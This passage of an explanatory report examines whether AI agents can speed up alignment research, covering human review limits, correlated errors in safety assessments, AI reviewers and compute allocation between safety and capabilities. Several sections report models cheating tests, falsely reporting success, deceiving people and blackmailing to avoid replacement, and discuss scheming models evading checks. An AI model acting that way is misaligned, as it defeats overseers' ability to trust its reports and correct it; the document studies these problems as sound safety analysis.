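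| Choosing the next experiment on a set problem | Jaffe and Sherburn | AI, by a modest and uncertain margin |
| Finding a proof of a stated claim | Unique Games proof | AI, on some very hard problems |
| Deciding whether a difference is more than noise | Jaffe and Sherburn | Experts |
| Choosing between research proposals | Baig and colleagues | Experts, who often disagree |
| Choosing what to measure | Indirect | Probably people |
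| Judging whether a result will hold for more capable models | One trial at production scale | Unclear, since people also struggle |
| Threat modelling, and combining evidence into a verdict | None in these studies | Untested |

The indirect evidence on choosing what to measure comes from a variant of four TasteVal problems in which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0, a later model, more often looked for public datasets that resembled the likely test. Its multiplier still fell from 1.12 to 0.54 with the scoring method hidden, but with four problems the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts it was compared with had seen the scoring method.

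That is some sign that models are learning to construct their own measures. But a true score existed, and Jaffe and Sherburn could use it to find out which of the models' tests were good. Neither a researcher nor an agent inventing a test for honesty has a hidden answer to compare it with.

In the invented time budgets, the empirical researcher had 8 essential hours in a 40-hour week, which limited the speedup to 5 times. Suppose half of those hours are spent choosing experiments and reading results against a fixed measure. If agents can take over that work, the limit doubles to 10. The conceptual researcher had 28 essential hours and a limit of 1.4. If 7 of those hours are spent proving claims that are already precise, handing that work to AI raises the limit only to 1.9, because most of the remaining time is spent working out what the claims should be. Both calculations assume that nobody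 has to spend time checking the agents' work.

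## Whether people can check the results fast enough

After its April experiment, Anthropic suggested that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them. According to Chen and colleagues, by August Anthropic's agents were producing far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them.

### A tenfold rise in output

Suppose a team of ten researchers works 400 hours a week and produces ten results, each of which takes 36 hours to produce and four to review. The team then hands production over to AI agents, which produce 100 results a week. Reviewing them all would take 400 hours, which is all of the team's time. If the team still spends only 40 hours a week on review, it checks ten results, as many as before.

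Better tools might then cut the review time from four hours to two.

| | Results per week | Hours to review all | Checked in 40 hours | Checked in 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the output, 4-hour reviews | 100 | 400 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 times the output, 2-hour reviews | 100 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 times the output, 2-hour reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 200 |

If each review takes four hours, the team can check at most 100 results a week, however many the agents produce. This is ten times the original number, which is the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law when review used to take a tenth of the time. Halving the review time doubles the limit.

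Halving the time people spend checking results may be difficult. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that agents make small judgement calls throughout a project, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. A reviewer therefore can't save time by checking only the parts that need judgement.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which applies similar arithmetic to jobs in general, notes that a shortage of reviewers doesn't make AI's output any less reliable. If 95 of the 100 results are right, the team has 95 true findings, but it can't tell which ones they are without checking.

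The amount of checked knowledge could even fall. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models a journal whose editor uses the scope of a paper to guess how much scrutiny it deserves. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of effort to write, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. When AI makes them easy to write, reviewers spend more of their time on weak work, and some stop reviewing because their reviews achieve less. If the editor in the model could see quality directly, making papers easier to write would never reduce checked knowledge.

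An AI company can assign staff to review results, so reviewers quitting is less of a risk. But its researchers also use signs of effort to decide what to read closely, and agents can give every result a polished write-up and a long appendix.

Checking seems manageable so far. Achim cites a survey in which 46 percent of scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Most of them therefore still gain time, unless they are checking too little. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once reviewers keep receiving more than they can handle. It reports that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two probably invented references that reviewers had missed.

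### The argument for undetected errors

Even reviewers with plenty of time might approve results that are wrong. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model even if no AI system is sabotaging the research. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The goal of automated alignment research is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next generation of AI agents is to be scheming. The estimate has to be low, and it also has to be calibrated. Of all the models given a 1 percent risk, about one in a hundred should really be scheming.
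2. Producing this assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about alignment. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw.
3. Agents that learn these tasks from human feedback will learn people's mistakes too, and reviewers with the same blind spots will approve the results.
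4. The assessment can therefore look convincing and still be badly wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that experts' mistakes are systematic. If they were mostly random, reviewers would catch many of one another's. The Institute's evidence for this premise comes from the history of science, including physicists' belief in the aether. Such cases show that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often this happens or whether it is happening in alignment.

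The Institute's researchers acknowledge that the argument also applies to research done entirely by people. To show that automation makes the problem worse, they must also show that AI's errors are harder to find than human ones.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find

The Institute's researchers give five reasons:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
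- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
- Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same errors.
- Agents produce more research, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections.
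- A solution for superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Some evidence already supports the first reason. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of attempts. People could catch these cases easily because they knew no honest solution existed, which they usually don't know about a research problem.

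Evidence for shared errors is less direct. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in Nature journals. Criticisms overlapped by 21 percent between pairs of AI reviewers and by 3 percent between pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers used models from three different companies, so copies of one model would probably overlap even more. Each AI reviewer could list at most five points, which may explain part of the difference. Overlap is harmless when the shared criticisms are right, but it suggests that AI reviewers on a panel will tend to miss the same things.

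The fifth reason applies mostly to the future. In January 2026 Leike wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced. Since then, a specialist has needed AI help to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A proof checker could confirm that proof, but no such program exists for a safety assessment.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

In the earlier example, a scheming model had about a 1 in 170,000 chance of passing all ten experiments if they were independent, but about 1 in 10 if they shared one doubtful assumption. How much passing affects a safety assessment also depends on how likely scheming seemed beforehand.

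Suppose agents write up the ten experiments as ten papers, developers initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the model was scheming, and a safe model would always pass. After the model passes all ten, the probability that it is scheming is about 1 in 680,000 if the experiments are independent, but about 1 in 41 if they share the assumption. Anyone who wrongly treated them as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 10,000, even if every paper reported its result correctly.

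Ten more papers based on the same assumption would leave the risk at about 1 in 41. A single experiment that didn't depend on the assumption, but was otherwise no better, would cut it to about 1 in 130. Counting papers can therefore greatly exaggerate how much faster a field is learning.

Reviewers can easily spot some connections between papers, such as a shared interpretability technique. The Institute's researchers worry more about the connections nobody has noticed. If an agent picked out the few papers that matter most, people would have to trust its choice. The Institute's researchers instead suggest asking agents to condense a large body of work into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have less to review and fewer connections to untangle.

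### Why corrections may come too late

Scientists make errors of judgement all the time, and later experiments usually expose them. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute explains in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) why alignment researchers may not be able to rely on later experiments to expose their errors. There is often a trade-off between getting direct feedback and getting it safely. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be misleading.

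Drug developers can move from safer, indirect tests to direct ones through animal studies and small trials. The direct test of a superintelligence is to deploy it and see whether it turns against people, and nobody may be able to undo the result. The safer tests use weaker models or rely on people to judge whether the research looks good.

A good reply is that developers have been correcting their mistakes on current models. *Alignment is not solved* describes several models from early 2025 that cheated on tests, deceived people or used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added training data targeting this kind of misbehaviour, and the rate fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike expects the change from today's models to an automated alignment researcher to be gradual. If every later step is also small, developers may keep catching failures while they are still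 minor.

Checking results works only if failures show up before a model can hide them or do irreversible damage. The Institute's researchers point out that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models write out their intentions as they reason. If later models stop doing this, developers could lose that warning just as mistakes become more dangerous.

### Is judging easier than doing?

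Leike's plan has depended from the start on work being easier to judge than to produce. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he defends this by noting that football fans can tell which team is winning and phone buyers can compare phones they could never build. If the same is true of alignment research, people can supervise researchers at least as capable as themselves.

His most relevant example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. Kim and colleagues note that each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted, which implies that each accepted about 23 percent. Two committees accepting that share at random would agree on 65 percent of decisions, so the actual agreement was only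 modestly better than chance. The reviewers detected some differences in quality with about a hundredth of the effort that went into the papers, but their judgements were very noisy.

Leike also argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers would struggle too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others. This is a strong argument against rejecting AI's work simply because a machine produced it. It doesn't show that people can evaluate the work well enough, since they might not be able to evaluate human research well enough either.

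He gives exceptions himself. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and work by an AI that is trying to deceive its reviewers may also be harder to check than to produce. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, finding a hidden flaw in it could take longer than rewriting it.

Leike's formal examples are puzzles whose solutions are quick to check once found, but proving that a puzzle has no solution can be much harder. Similarly, people can often confirm a flaw that an AI reports in a safety argument, but they can't easily confirm its claim that there are no flaws. People can test a fix for sycophancy, but an overall safety assessment is a claim that a model won't do anything terrible in any situation it is likely to meet, which is more like claiming that a puzzle has no solution.

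### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of evaluating automated alignment research well enough. An automated researcher only needs to match the best people in the field, who already review one another's work, and much of its output would be ordinary experimental science.

People can also evaluate the process behind a result. We trust a colleague's calculation partly because we know the colleague is careful. To get similar evidence about an AI, researchers could study how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't, and examine its internal workings. Carlsmith would first automate experimental research and then use that research to improve these methods, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work.

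He adds that review doesn't have to hold up the research, because agents could keep working while people read the results and intervene only if they find a problem. In the example of the ten-person team, this would remove the waiting but not the 400 hours of reading.

Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies have to evaluate its work too. One objection is that companies can often wait for the results. A firm can let an AI run its marketing and see whether sales rise, without learning to judge the plan in advance. The pressure to evaluate work early should be greater where failures are expensive or slow to appear, as with drugs, but even there a company can eventually run a trial.

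He is less confident about conceptual research, and he accepts that any safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. His optimism is therefore better supported for the individual experiments than for the final estimate.

### Help from AI reviewers

AI can both produce and review research. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60 percent on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48 percent for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer raised. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, often because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions. Newer models are probably better reviewers.

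AI has been less successful at reaching verdicts. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94 percent, teams with AI help scored 91 percent, and teams led by AI scored about 37 percent. AI help might still be worthwhile if it saved enough time, but AI could not replace human judgement in that study.

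In its August experiment, Anthropic used AI both to approve the agents' code and to look for cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 searched about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39. The company was cautiously optimistic that the search had found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. But the agents were also running Opus 4.8, so if the model didn't recognise something as cheating when it did the work, it might not recognise it as a reviewer either.

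*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) also argues, about science in general, that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence. An AI reviewer can reduce the time people spend checking each result, but if it relies on the same mistaken theory as the researcher, its approval provides little more evidence than another paper based on that theory would.

### Training on tasks people can check

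People would have fewer errors to catch if developers could train AI to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. Rewarding work that people approve of won't achieve this, because people can't reliably tell whether work on these tasks is right. Developers could instead train a model on related tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over.

Carlsmith writes that researchers could test this by training a model on easy physics problems and seeing how it does on harder ones that they can still mark, before relying on it for problems they can't. Anthropic hopes that better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, developed on tasks with clear answers, could help train agents to evaluate vaguer work, such as planning a research project.

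The Institute's researchers object that the training can only be as good as the answers it uses. Suppose researchers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design better ones. If the existing tests all miss some subtle form of dishonesty, the model may learn to miss it too, and its high training score won't reveal the problem. Leike similarly wrote in 2022 that relying mainly on generalisation instead of evaluation would mean "flying blind".

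Another option is to divide a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by using debate to narrow a disagreement to a point that a person can settle. The Institute's researchers think this could help. But current methods assume that someone can judge each part correctly and that the parts are easy to recombine. The pieces of evidence in a safety assessment may be connected in many hidden ways.

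In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reported that Anthropic had made little headway on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing on them for much of 2025. He wasn't sure why, but guessed that the fuzzy tasks whose answers Anthropic knew didn't benefit from more reasoning, which left its methods little to improve.

Leike doesn't think automated alignment research has to wait for a solution. Researchers can already measure progress on several problems. For others, they could write marking guides and revise the guides whenever agents found a way to game them. They could also have agents replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch flukes, but not a false assumption shared by every run.

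The Institute's researchers propose testing models on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ends, because the answers are known but the models can't have memorised them. Judging these well would be a reason to trust a model more on open problems, but only limited evidence, because solved problems are probably easier to check than unsolved ones.

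## Whether alignment research keeps pace with capabilities research

Faster alignment research doesn't necessarily make AI safer, because AI also speeds up the capabilities research that creates the danger. If both go faster, alignment researchers get more done each month but have less time before dangerous systems are built.

### Ten years of alignment work

Suppose that, without AI's help, alignment researchers would need 10 more years to learn how to align very powerful AI, and capabilities researchers would need 12 more years to build it. If AI makes alignment research *a* times as fast and capabilities research *c* times as fast, alignment researchers need 10/*a* years and capabilities researchers need 12/*c* years. Alignment researchers finish in time only if *a*/*c* is at least 10/12, or about 0.83.

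| Capabilities speedup (c) | Alignment speedup (a) | Time available | Alignment work done, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 years | 12 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 12 years | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 years | 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 years | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 months | 12 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 months | 6 |

If AI makes alignment research five times as fast but capabilities research ten times as fast, researchers will complete only half as much alignment work before a given capability level is reached as they would have without AI. This would be true even though a fivefold speedup is more than almost any earlier tool has provided. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, so the company's alignment research would also have to go twice as fast to keep the same pace relative to capabilities.

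The ratio matters less if some of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose nobody can shorten one of the ten years of alignment work, perhaps because researchers need to watch a model in ordinary use for that long. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, alignment takes 5.5 years and finishes within the six years available. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, alignment takes 23 months and misses the 14-month deadline.

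The example also assumes that researchers can do alignment work at any time, but some of it has to wait until there are advanced models to study or to do the research.

### A critical period of 6 to 12 months

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. This could be true even if people had already worked on the problem for much longer. If they work at the old pace for ten years and AI then makes research 100 times as fast for one year, that year supplies 100 of the 110 years' worth of work, or 91 percent. One reason to want such a burst, which Carlsmith gives in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, is that alignment may need a lot of labour quickly, and people are slow and few.

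*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, disputes what it calls the "big" claim, that a lack of AI capability holds back alignment research, which will therefore become more productive as AI becomes more dangerous. The paper argues that structural barriers are a bigger obstacle than a lack of intelligence, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity.

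If that is right, a laboratory can't count on a smarter model to solve its problems at the last moment. It might still have to decide which agents get chips, who may stop an experiment and who checks the results. If it spent the first three months of a six-month critical period settling these questions, it would lose half the period.

Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a plan and prominent leaders but reportedly never received most of its promised compute. An Anthropic study cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make those sessions about five times as fast, while doubling the model's speed would shorten them by only about a tenth.

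But intelligence still limits some of the work. The best model in Baig and colleagues' test could barely tell which research proposals experts preferred, and better institutions wouldn't fix that. Capabilities research also needs institutions, though companies have had commercial reasons to build them for years.

### A forecast that capabilities research speeds up first

One forecaster expects AI to make most areas of capabilities research ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research. If capabilities research reached that speedup in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032, capabilities research would make 20 years' worth of progress in those two years, compared with two years' worth for alignment research.

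The forecaster chose five areas of safety research, including interpretability and alignment theory, and five of capabilities research, including training efficiency and data generation. Each area got a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that should be easier for AI to speed up. The scores combine the forecaster's judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

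| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Little need for compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little harm from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

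The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers get clearer feedback than alignment researchers, because they can see whether a model scores higher or costs less to run, but they need more compute, which extra AI labour doesn't supply. Most of the remaining gap exists because capabilities research relies more on engineering, is less vulnerable to scheming AI and makes more money.

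The result is sensitive to the weights, since raising the weight on compute from 2.5 to 5.5 would put safety research slightly ahead. Scores for safety and capabilities areas also overlap. Alignment theory scored lowest, but improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, scored below three of the five safety areas because it needs so much compute.

The forecaster spent about a week on the model, called it highly uncertain and asked readers to take its conclusions lightly. The model leaves out human bottlenecks, how easily people can divide the work and whether researchers will move between areas. It also ranks the areas without estimating how long the gap between them will last.

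One reader disagreed with the scores for task length. To learn whether a change has made an AI better at week-long tasks, capabilities researchers must wait a week for the AI to finish them or find a faster proxy. Much alignment research can use tasks that take minutes or hours, so it might speed up sooner than the scores imply.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay gave a deeper reason to expect capabilities to come first. Capabilities researchers can eventually check their work against revenue and try again if they fail, whereas alignment researchers depend on possibly faulty human judgement and may not get a second chance. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that results are hard to evaluate in capabilities research too, which should slow it down and encourage companies to solve this problem. But he warns that the solutions may arrive only after AI progress has used up much of the time alignment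 needed.

### Why alignment might keep up

Alignment and capabilities research use many of the same skills. An agent that can write training code, run experiments and interpret scores can work on either. When Anthropic had agents repair ten alignment failures in August, it used Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, rather than one built for alignment. Any improvement in these models that speeds up capabilities research should therefore help alignment research too, at least with its experiments.

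Alignment work that needs little compute could even benefit more from AI help than research that needs more compute. In the model of labour and compute, such work might need an uplift of only about 2.4 to double its pace, compared with 4 for research that depends equally on both. Alignment teams could then keep up with capabilities teams while getting considerably less help from AI.

A laboratory can also change the ratio directly by moving resources. Suppose it gives 6 percent of its research staff and compute to alignment and the rest to capabilities. If it doubles alignment's share to 12 percent, alignment research could proceed up to twice as fast, while capabilities research would lose only about 6 percent of its inputs. AI labour is especially easy to move, because the laboratory can assign the same agents to different projects without hiring or retraining anyone.

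The gain would be smaller if the new researchers were less useful or had to wait for the same few experts. Africa thinks the difficulty of turning vague concerns into precise questions limits alignment research more than execution does, and wants the field to stop funding extra capacity for implementation. Extra agents would do little to relieve that bottleneck.

Companies could also give alignment researchers better tools than their colleagues have. The forecaster suggests letting safety researchers use each new model for a month before capabilities researchers get it. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a much longer delay, such as nine months, for the models that companies use in AI research.

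The remaining option is to slow capabilities research. Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead, so this option depends partly on what its rivals do.

### A model of compute allocation

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of one laboratory to study how much safety it could gain by moving compute. The laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capabilities research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of irreversibly losing control along the way. The timing and the risk come from a worked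 example by the AI Futures Project, so Gan's results show what those assumptions imply and are not forecasts.

Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces the risk from later models. With 5 percent of compute, researchers learn enough to halve that risk about every eight months. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the laboratory learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute share. If *s* is the share of compute that goes to safety, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

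y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

Raising *s*, the share of compute used for safety, from 5 to 14.8 percent nearly triples safety compute but makes learning only 36 percent faster. This still cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. The extra compute would otherwise have served customers, who lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from the laboratory's services over the 18 months.

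For the same loss to customers, safety research reduces risk more when it is done earlier, because early knowledge protects against every later model and serving customers is worth less while the models are weaker. If safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent halfway through the development of capabilities, the chance of catastrophe drops from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent, it drops to 14 percent.

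Taking compute from capabilities research gives researchers more time to learn, but perhaps less than expected. In Gan's model, halving capabilities research's share of compute delays the final system by only about four months, because total compute doubles every six months and research speed depends on the square root of compute. The delay also makes customers wait longer for better models and for any chips that capabilities research will eventually free up.

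Gan finds that extra compute for safety research should usually come from serving customers, if the freed chips could be used immediately. This changes when capabilities research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, because slowing that research then becomes the more efficient way to reduce risk. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capabilities research, though the 73 percent also includes free users and internal use.

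In the model, safety research falls behind capabilities research. By the end of the 18 months, better models have made capabilities research ten times as fast and growing compute has nearly tripled that speed, whereas safety learning at a fixed share of compute hasn't sped up. If AI also accelerates safety learning, the risk should fall further. On the other hand, Gan assumes in the main results that lessons from weaker models apply fully to stronger ones and that the danger ends when the final system is complete. If the danger continues, a similar policy with constant shares leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

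The results also depend on how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Gan points out that nobody has measured this in terms of risk. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the risk near 1 percent a month without delaying development by more than a year. The final model's risk would have to fall 57-fold, which would take at least 17 months even if every chip were used for safety research. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both goals.

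In Gan's allocation model, cutting capabilities research without adding safety compute raises the risk if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as assumed. At the slower pace, the laboratory spends longer running dangerous models and doesn't learn enough in the extra time to compensate.

### How laboratories divided their resources in 2026

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute between July 13 and 20. AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If roughly three-quarters of Anthropic's compute went to research, safety received about 4.5 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumes. The AI Futures Project has suggested a minimum of 25 percent for published safety research during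 a slowdown.

One week is a small sample, and Anthropic relied on employees' best-effort labels. The figure also covers safety work generally, so alignment research may have received less. Anthropic said it expected its numbers to change if companies coordinated to slow down.

Companies have published more about the growth of AI labour. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, when about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures cover research as a whole, so they don't show whether alignment teams get more or less AI labour than capabilities teams.

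Better disclosure would require deciding what counts as safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job on their chips and have outside auditors check the totals. Any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This rule would stop companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety research, but it could also undercount alignment work, because some of that work makes models more useful.

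Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That could be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capabilities research. But if the error is a share of total compute, it would exceed everything Anthropic currently spends on safety, so an audit might not show whether a company had doubled its safety research or stopped it.
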